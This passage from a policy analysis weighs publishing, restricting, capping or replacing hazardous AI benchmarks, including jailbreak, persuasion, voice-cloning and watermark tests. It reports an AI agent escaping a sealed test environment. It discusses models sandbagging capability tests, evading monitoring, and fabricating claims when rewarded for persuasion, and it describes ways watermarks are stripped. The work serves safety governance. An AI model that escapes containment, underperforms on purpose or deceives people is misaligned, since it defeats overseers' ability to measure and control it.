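Publication informs both attackers and defenders, so the case for restriction depends on who benefits more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that attackers gain little from knowledge they would soon have had anyway or can't apply. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. The same considerations apply to defenders, but they also need a remedy that exists and is practical to spread.

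It often makes sense to publish a software flaw once the software's maker has had time to fix it. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may well find the flaw by themselves, even if it isn't published.

Synthetic media are hard to defend against. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which no software update can remove. Automatic detection might help, but it could mean monitoring private calls and flagging innocent ones. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news so that others could study the threat, found that after a detector filtered out the articles it recognised,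 the remaining ones were harder to catch.

A remedy can also exist but be too expensive to adopt widely. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

Publication can help defenders and still leave the public worse off. Suppose that without publication, criminals would need 12 months to use a technique and defenders would need 24 months to protect against it, leaving the public exposed for 12 months. If publication cuts the criminals' time to 3 months and the defenders' to 18, defenders save six months, but the public is exposed for 15. If the defence were a patch that took two months, the public would not be exposed.

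Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They left out the other benefits of open science and said their framework should be only one part of a decision.

Their account leads to different conclusions in the four fields where tests have hazardous targets. It seems to favour publishing exploit tests, because software makers can patch the flaws, though training a model on such a test also improves its ability to exploit other flaws. Defences for images and voices are slow, but the graders are already public. The strongest candidate for withholding is still the model that predicts changes in political belief, because no equivalent of a patch can protect the public from persuasion.

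### Competition for first place

The argument that published tests encourage racing is that leaderboards influence what developers work on, and that developers who can see their rivals' scores will cut corners on safety to get ahead. There is a formal model of the second idea.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, imagine two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state i has a research capability x_i, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ. The state then chooses a level of safety s_i between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is k_i = x_i − s_i. Its probability of winning against state j is

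$$P_i=\frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i}+e^{m k_j}}$$

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably better performance brings victory. When m is 0, the result is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 in performance gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 77% when m is 6 and 98% when m is 20.

The winner puts the technology into use. This succeeds with probability s_i, and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A successful win is worth 1 and a disaster 0. If the rival wins and succeeds, the loser gets 1 − η, where η is enmity, the cost of seeing the other side win. Each state chooses its safety level to maximise

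$$u_i=s_iP_i+(1-\eta)\,s_jP_j$$

The model compares three conditions: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. When both capabilities are public, states compete less if the gap is wide, because the weaker one has little hope of catching up, but they cut safety sharply if they are nearly level, because a small gain could decide the race. In the extreme case, where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the states (η), up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9 and a lead of 0.09, safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%.

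Private knowledge is dangerous for a different reason, which is that a state that knows it is weak but can't see its rival's capability takes risks in the hope that the rival is weak too. Whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on decisiveness, m. In the paper's main example, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, public knowledge is the most dangerous condition only when m is above about 6. Below that, private knowledge is more dangerous because luck plays a larger part and evenly matched rivals gain less by cutting corners. Ignorance of one's own capability is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but a developer that tests its models can hardly choose it.

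Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of a large arsenal without showing it, and the US Air Force, believing itself far behind, pressed for a rapid build-up. By 1961 the Americans had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the United States learned from the public launch of Sputnik that it was narrowly behind in space, and it hurried to catch up. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them as illustrations.

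The result weakens the racing argument as a general reason to hide scores. Several companies can sell voice-cloning systems at once, so a slightly better score is unlikely to win the whole market. But a race for an AI system that gave its owner a lasting military advantage might be decisive enough to make publication dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one, which could describe some AI development today.

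The model is of little use for assessing the other idea, that a leaderboard directs effort, because it fixes each state's capability in advance and has only two contestants. A published test therefore can't make either one more capable or attract a third. The history of machine learning is better evidence for that idea, since competition over shared benchmarks has driven much of the field's progress. In a summary of their work for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model.

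### Between public and secret

A developer has many options between publishing a test in full and hiding it. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort these options by what to release, when, and to whom. A research team might release a paper but not its code, or a weak version of a system before a strong one. It might wait for a fixed date, or until someone else reproduces the work. It might give access to everyone, to people who apply, or to a small group who already trust one another.

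Developers can share sensitive material privately with governments and other laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a proposal from an association of leading AI developers, assigns each kind of information about a biological test to one of three audiences. The public would get the research question, the general method, the main results and the study's limitations. Trusted networks of officials, researchers and other developers would also get the detailed methods and some account of how the testers got the best performance from the model. Private question sets would go only to those who need them for a decision. Details of a model's weaknesses would be restricted in the same way, at least until someone fixes them or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. The data used to make a model better at the test would also stay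 private.

Some of this sharing already happens. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, a 2025 comparison of safety reports, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025)

 notes that several developers give national AI safety institutes many details of their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other firms share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. It adds that details of how the firms use the agreement are unclear, a common difficulty with private arrangements.

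A sanitised example shows outsiders what a test is like without the hazardous parts. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to publish at least one question and answer, redacted where necessary, and to state whether the question is typical. Their example entry puts its sample question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. They also recommend that developers who withhold other sensitive details show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

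Publishing a small random sample of real tasks lets outsiders run part of the test themselves. If a model exploits 17% of a test's flaws, a random sample of 30 flaws would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to expose a wildly wrong claim but not a modest exaggeration. Someone other than the developer should draw the sample, since a developer could pick tasks that make its test look good. Each published task also becomes less useful for later testing, because future models may train on it.

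Vetted access lets approved outsiders see everything, but it depends on the quality of the vetting. In 2019, Ovadya and Whittlestone found researchers vetting applicants with improvised Google searches, and proposed a shared system so that each team would not have to do its own vetting. Narrow restrictions are also easier to defend. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) keeps open access as the default for biological data and proposes controls only for a small class of new data that could give AI models dangerous abilities. These controls would apply before the data became generally available, while they can still work.

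### MLCommons' disclosure rules

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has combined several of these options. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce material it would normally refuse to provide. Resisting jailbreaks is a safe target, but the tasks are hazardous because they are a collection of attacks that often work.

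| | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | Exact prompts, templates, code and the identity of each attack |
| Grader | Scoring rubric, stages and measured error rates | Component models, their prompts and decision thresholds |
| Scores | Overall grade for each system; results by type of harm or attack, pooled across systems | Each system's results by type of harm or attack |

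MLCommons gives two reasons for keeping the attacks secret. Publishing them would make misuse easier, and developers could train their models to resist those particular prompts without making them safer in general. The consortium treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow rather than the typical case. Among other things, it considered how severe and reversible the harm would be, whether the material had any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lacked information or physical resources.

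For weapons capable of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all systems. But for child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for individual systems in future, because child safety experts advised that these would help the organisations that respond to it. MLCommons also requires such detailed results to include margins of error. The detailed scores are secret partly because version 1.0 can't meet this requirement. It has only 24 starting prompts for each type of harm, and its automatic grader still makes too many mistakes.

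The earlier version 0.5 of the benchmark also kept its attacks secret, and MLCommons anonymised the results. The newer rules are more open about scores but not about attacks, which roughly matches the difference in risk between publishing the two.

### What restriction costs

Outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see. McCaslin and colleagues complain that companies often report results from private tests with little documentation, or alter a public test without explaining the changes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for data on how models did on each question, which would let other researchers examine the questions as well as the totals. Even so, it accepts that access controls and staged releases will be necessary. A developer could partly meet this request by publishing the result for each question and withholding the question's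 text.

Restriction also leaves insiders to check their own work. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. MLCommons keeps its full evidence for authorised auditors, but so far the review of its attack code has come from one of its own member organisations. That is better than no review, but an outside review would be more convincing. Ovadya and Whittlestone write that restriction can also concentrate power in the few groups that keep their access.

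Copies may appear even if the original is withheld. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own, partly to show that holding back was futile. Researchers often argue that if they don't publish, someone else will. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a researcher should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, since everyone can use the same excuse. This is a good reason for a field to agree on common rules, but it doesn't help much once one group has ignored them. Withdrawing a face dataset doesn't remove the copies either, because its makers can't retrieve them. Delay can still be valuable if defenders use the time, as companies that withhold their voice systems hope they will.

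Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A laboratory can reduce this risk by stating publicly what kinds of material it withholds and why, as MLCommons did, so that there is no hidden attempt to discover.

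## The case for a ceiling on the score

A developer can keep testing for a dangerous ability and decide in advance how high a score it will accept. The test still provides warning, and the developer has committed to stop or take precautions at a set score. Proposals for a ceiling differ in what should happen once a model reaches it.

### Four kinds of ceiling

Under a release gate, a developer may build a model that scores above the limit but may not offer it to users without suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, works mainly this way. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself, or find and exploit important flaws automatically. OpenAI may release such a model only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The best argument for a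 gate is that nobody has to give up a useful ability. A software company can use the same skill to find flaws in its own products, and OpenAI notes that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. Developers also have a reason to build good safeguards, because they can then release the model sooner. But the dangerous model still exists, and someone could steal it.

A stop in training prevents the developer from rewarding a model for scores above the limit. If s is the score and c is the limit, the reward is

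$$r=\min(s,c)$$

Once all of a model's answers reach c, they earn the same reward, and training on that score has nothing left to reinforce. One of the voice-cloning systems described earlier already caps its reward for speaker similarity at a cosine of 0.85. The best argument for capping the score during training is that nobody can steal an ability that was never built, or bring it out with a clever prompt. If Yang, Wang and colleagues are right that similarity gains become hard to hear above a certain level, a developer also loses almost nothing by stopping there. But the cap has to be low enough, and 0.85 looks too high to stop clones from passing a bank's voice check. Hong and colleagues found that two genuine recordings of one speaker typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, although scores vary by encoder.

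Under a reporting limit, the developer announces that a model is above a threshold but doesn't publish its exact score or ranking. Officials and customers still get the warning, but nobody can advertise first place. In the racing model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is most dangerous when rivals are nearly level, and a single broad category hides how close they are. The category also hides a lot that defenders might want to know, because models that exploit 20% and 90% of a test's flaws could both be "above threshold". Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research likewise did not reveal how close it had come to doing so.

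The last kind is a limit agreed across companies. A company that holds back alone may lose customers and researchers to a rival that does not, and the public may be no safer. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model at one of the dangerous levels without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change, and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and it must remain more protective than the rival. An agreement between companies would make them less likely to need such a clause.

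### OpenAI's persuasion threshold

OpenAI set a ceiling on persuasion and later removed it. The first version of its framework, published in December 2023, rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Medium persuasion meant content about as effective as typical human writing, such as news articles and online conversations, and High meant content more effective than most human writing. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which OpenAI described as a powerful weapon for controlling nation states.

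The company would release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated High or lower. Both limits applied to persuasion.

One of the tests used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI had its models write replies to existing posts. Human evaluators then read each post with either a model's reply or a person's, and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. Each model's score was a percentile, the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model got a higher rating than a randomly chosen human reply. The older GPT-3.5 scored at the 38th percentile, and o3-mini, a reasoning model released in January 2025, scored at the 82nd.

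TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported at the time that OpenAI wanted to keep its models from becoming too persuasive. OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium and said that none of its models was clearly superhuman, which it defined as above the 95th percentile.

That rating is hard to reconcile with the written levels. A model whose replies beat human ones 82% of the time is more persuasive than most people on that forum, which sounds like High. OpenAI could have answered that Reddit comments are a small part of human writing, that a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind, and that persuasion tests often disagree with one another. But for the same reasons, the test could not show whether a model had crossed the threshold. Outsiders could not know what score would have made OpenAI hold a model back.

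In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, along with the Low and Medium levels. The framework now covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. By "severe" OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the source of content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

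Critics replied in Fortune that month. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought downgrading the risk was a mistake while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology policy, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion can be very dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle the problem, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

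OpenAI's decision follows fairly directly from its definition of severe harm. A campaign of lies that changed the result of an election might kill nobody and do no damage that could be measured in money, so it could fall outside that definition. It is reasonable to have a separate policy for catastrophes, but that doesn't mean smaller harms need no ceiling. The substitutes also work differently. A ban on political campaigning limits what customers may do with a persuasive model, whereas the old levels limited how persuasive a model OpenAI could build or release. OpenAI didn't explain why the weapon it had described in 2023 no longer counted as a severe risk.

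### Manipulation thresholds at Google DeepMind and in Europe

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed its threshold, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches this level if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. DeepMind reviews the case for such a model's safety before releasing it.

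DeepMind's threshold is narrower than OpenAI's old one. A model that wins arguments about films would not reach it, however persuasive it was. But DeepMind doesn't define "substantially" or "severe scale" numerically, so it has to decide which test results meet the description. It also has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, which is itself a difficult measurement problem.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make important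 decisions. Its particular concerns include long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

The code does not set a maximum score. Each company defines its own measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached, and decides in advance which risks it will accept. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that its tests missed some of what the model can do. OpenAI signed the code a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, which committed it to assessing a closely related risk. A public code can therefore keep a risk under review after a company loses interest in it.

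### The 2026 proposal for agreed limits

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a limit that several companies could share. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and he published OpenAI's own figures. He suggested common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone.

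A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the text has N tokens and the model gives probability p_i to the one that actually comes next at position i, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a ceiling on ability means setting a minimum perplexity. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions.

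On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned the idea into a policy proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far AI could exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

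Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. In September OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sealed test environment, and they said the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as their essay, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a company could agree to the principle before the limit is set, but the proposal does not restrict anyone until someone sets it.

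Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. A Chinese news report on his post, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives the details.

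Kaplan's main objection was that pretraining loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and so looked more advanced, yet it scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

OpenAI's figures support this objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining despite being almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining. Pretraining improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so a limit on perplexity would restrict more now than it would have then.

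Kaplan also warned that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. If companies could no longer improve pretraining, he said, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Alongside loss, he proposed tracking what a model can do once training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

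The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had raised some of the same problems two days earlier and still supported a limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of gaming the limit with a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but there may be subtler ones, and it is sometimes unclear whether a change in training is a trick at all.

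They also worry about an overhang, a stock of improvements that companies discover but do not use while the limit is in force. A company that broke the rule, or a thief who stole the discoveries, could then advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress later does more harm than the extra time does good. Christiano weighed a similar trade between progress now and progress later for agents. Larsen and colleagues regard gains outside pretraining as a reason to add further limits, not to reject this one. Overall, they think the proposal would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance, though they prefer other ways of slowing progress.

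The exchange leaves a good case for using perplexity as one measurement among several, but a poor case for making it the only limit. Governments have already had trouble with another single number. In 2023 the United States set a threshold for government oversight at 10²⁶ calculations in training. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that thresholds of this kind miss dangerous systems that need little computing power, such as small models that the Ukrainian military runs on modest hardware, and catch powerful ones that pose no such threat. They add that officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, which made the limits easy to bargain away. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls, using computing power as the boundary. Within four months it announced it would withdraw the new rules, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy.

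A limit on perplexity has the same weakness. Perplexity does not measure how well a system imitates a voice or fakes a photograph, so the limit would miss most systems specialised for either task. A ceiling on a hacking or manipulation score is more closely tied to the harm, provided the test is accurate enough to support a ceiling.

### What a score on 40 tasks can show

Suppose companies agree not to release any model that can solve more than 50% of a certain class of hacking tasks. They test a new model on 40 tasks drawn at random from that class, and it solves 18, or 45%. The standard error of this figure is

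$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{40}}\approx 0.079$$

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. The test cannot show whether the model is above or below the ceiling. A model with a true rate of 55% would solve 18 tasks or fewer about 13% of the time, so a company that could rerun the test on fresh tasks and choose which result to report would soon get such a score.

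The outcome therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator must show that the model is over the limit, the model has to solve at least 26 tasks (65%) for the whole interval to lie above 50%. If the company must show that the model is under the limit, the model can solve at most 14 (35%). A safety margin like the one in the EU code pushes the effective ceiling towards the lower figure.

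More tasks would help. With about 380, a score of 45% would have an interval of roughly 40% to 50%. ExploitGym's 898 flaws would narrow it to about 42% to 48%, which is enough to enforce the ceiling if those flaws fairly represent the class the companies care about. Tests of persuasion can also use thousands of ratings, as OpenAI's did. But a large sample reduces only random error, so it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Running the same 40 tasks many times also shows only how well the model does on those 40.

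Perplexity is also hard to compare across companies because models divide text differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same overall probability. One divides it into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 4. The other divides it into 80 longer tokens and has a perplexity of 4 raised to the power 100/80, or about 5.7, although it predicts the passage equally well. Mowshowitz thinks such differences make perplexity hard to regulate. Larsen and colleagues are less concerned because they expect that a third party could easily build one shared test. The test would also need a common unit, such as loss per character.

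### Low scores on purpose, saturation and general ability

Unlike an ordinary benchmark, a ceiling gives a developer a reason to want its model to score low. The developer might test the model with poor tools or too little time. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Checks designed to stop cheating on ordinary benchmarks don't help much here. For example, an agent that fails to submit ExploitGym's secret value may not have tried.

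OpenAI responds by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and treating the result as a minimum. If it suspects sandbagging, its framework calls for a testing method that overcomes the problem or a cautious estimate of the highest score the model could have reached. Larsen and colleagues suggest that outside auditors read the training methods and data, then give the model some extra training to bring out any hidden ability. Auditors would need extensive access to do this. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host independent evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk teams. If other companies did the same, the agreed limits would have at least part of the inspection system that Altman and Brockman left out.

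Saturation causes less trouble for a ceiling than for a leaderboard. A release gate only has to show whether a model is above the threshold, so the test doesn't need to distinguish between models far above it. The threshold should be set where the test is most informative, well away from the top of the scale. Limits that change over time are harder to maintain, because each new level may need a harder test, and every change of test gives companies a chance to negotiate a looser limit. Perplexity has an advantage here. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that pretraining loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But the lowest possible value of perplexity is unknown, which Pachocki listed among the difficulties with his proposal.

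The remaining objection is that some dangerous skills improve whenever a model gets better in general. A developer can stop rewarding a model for writing exploits, but if hacking skill is largely a by-product of better programming and reasoning, the score will keep rising. Developers could limit general ability, as the perplexity proposal would, but this would also hold back skill in medicine and mathematics. It would be imprecise too, because nobody could say beforehand which skills would appear at which level of perplexity. For hacking, a release gate with strong safeguards seems more practical. A ceiling during training suits voice cloning better, because developers deliberately reward speaker similarity and can choose the level at which that reward ends.

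## The case for measuring something else

A ceiling leaves the dangerous score in place as the measure of progress, and developers still compete on it until they reach the limit. The alternative is to replace the score. Researchers would still work on speech, images, persuasion and software security, but the benchmarks would measure a property that is safer to maximise.

The best argument for measuring something else is that it uses competition instead of fighting it. If a leaderboard ranks systems on a different property, researchers will look for different methods, and nobody has to stop work or keep a secret. But it is hard to find a replacement that people can measure and that does not bring the danger back in another form.

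### An accuracy floor for persuasion

A persuasion benchmark could count a change of opinion only if the AI system's claims were accurate enough. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, write this as a constrained problem. Let μ₀ be the listener's degree of belief before the conversation, μ_T the belief afterwards, and L a score for how honestly the system argued. The goal is to

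$$\text{maximise}\;\;\mu_T-\mu_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad L\ge L_0$$

where L₀ is the lowest acceptable level of honesty.

A persuasion benchmark could count a system's persuasive effect as zero unless its claims average at least 80 out of 100 for accuracy. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports results that show how this would work. People discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it, and a second AI system checked the claims online. When GPT-4o argued for the theories, belief rose by 11.9 points and its claims averaged 67.5 for accuracy. When it argued against them, belief fell by 12.9 points and its claims averaged 87.0. Under the rule, GPT-4o would get no credit for promoting conspiracy theories and full credit for debunking them.

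In a further experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but promoting the theories now raised belief by only 4.6 points. The claims in those conversations averaged 85.6 for accuracy, so this smaller effect would still pass the floor. Costello and colleagues attribute the effect to true statements arranged to mislead, such as suggestive facts without their context. A floor of 86 would exclude these conversations and keep the debunking ones, but the margin is too thin to rely on. Checking the conclusion as well as the claims would be safer, since the same fact-checking procedure rated 91% of the conspiracy theories false. This check doesn't help with political questions that have no factual answer.

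A system could also raise its average by adding accurate trivia. *Verification Required* (2026), a study of AI persuasion, uses a stricter rule: the persuader scores zero if a reliable check catches a single lie. This rule would penalize honest systems too. Even when GPT-4o was instructed to be truthful, about 4% of its debunking claims were false, and a conversation contained about 12 checkable claims. If the errors were independent, 1 − 0.96¹², or about 39%, of the debunking conversations would score zero.

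Wei and colleagues trained models with a penalty instead of a floor. Small language models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, and another model played the juror. Rewarding belief change alone had more than quadrupled the number of fabricated claims, so the team subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive tactic a prosecutor used. The penalty cut the number of these tactics by more than half, but persuasion improved by only about a quarter. With a penalty, lying can still increase the reward. A lie that raised the juror's belief by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, would gain more than the 0.3 it lost, and a second fabrication in the same trial would incur no further penalty. A floor avoids both problems if L counts every false claim.

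A floor may reduce honest persuaders' effectiveness only slightly. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that an AI system that provided relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points. The study detected no difference between this effect and that of a system that was trying to persuade.

### Realism that stays detectable

An image benchmark could count quality only if software can still identify the pictures as synthetic after people have compressed and edited them. The usual way to make this possible is a watermark, a pattern too faint to see that the generator builds into each picture and a detector can find. Let Q be a quality score on which higher is better, D the share of synthetic pictures that the detector still identifies after editing, and F the share of real photographs that it flags by mistake. One possible rule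 is

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}Q & \text{if } D\ge 0.95 \text{ and } F\le 0.01\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The limit on F matters because a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect D. Even at 1%, a large website would get about 10,000 false alarms for every million real photographs.

Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, measured D for eight watermarking methods at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. They edited marked pictures with five AI editors, for example to swap an object or change the style, and then applied seven distortions separately, including compression and blur. For four of the methods, the detector still identified more than 99% of the pictures on average with each editor. For an older method, Tree-Ring, it identified between 36% and 47%. Another method, HSTR, would pass the 95% rule with two of the editors and fail with the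 other three, so a benchmark would have to choose its editors in advance.

Researchers already report both image quality and how well a watermark survives editing. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) gives FID for image quality, along with the accuracy with which a detector reads the watermark after compression, cropping and brightness changes. Ranking generators by a score that combines the two would be new. For speech, the edits would include telephone compression and background noise.

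Persuasive text can carry a watermark too, but editing weakens it quickly. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, analyse a common method in which each token provides a little evidence that depends on that token and the h tokens before it. If an editor replaces a random share δ of the tokens, the share of the evidence that survives is

$$\rho=(1-\delta)^{h+1}$$

With h at 4, replacing a tenth of the tokens leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the evidence. Equally reliable detection would then need about 2.9 times as much text, because the required length grows by 1/ρ².

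Passing such a test would show that a watermark survives ordinary handling, but not that it is impossible to remove. Delbianco and colleagues note that no watermark can be guaranteed against a determined attacker who can keep altering the output and checking that its quality holds up. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 image watermarks and found that some which withstood standard distortions were highly vulnerable to a second watermark added on top. Someone running an open-weight generator may also be able to switch the watermark off. A paired score is therefore most useful for protecting people from synthetic media made with mainstream products.

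Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them, as far as this is technically feasible. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance, generally calls for both a watermark and digitally signed metadata. But *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that the law requires neither a shared test nor an independent audit. A benchmark that measured both quality and detectability could serve as the shared test.

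### Naturalness without likeness

Speech researchers already measure how natural a voice sounds separately from how closely it matches a particular person's, so a safer benchmark could rank systems on naturalness alone. Each system would read the same sentences in an invented voice, and listeners would rate the speech without hearing a recording of any real person. Imitating someone would then not improve a developer's ranking.

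The benchmark could also give no credit for a voice that happens to match a real person who has not consented. If N is the naturalness rating, v the embedding of the synthetic voice, and u₁ to u_K the embeddings of K such people, the rule is

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}N & \text{if } \mathrm{SIM}(v,u_k)<t \text{ for every } k\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

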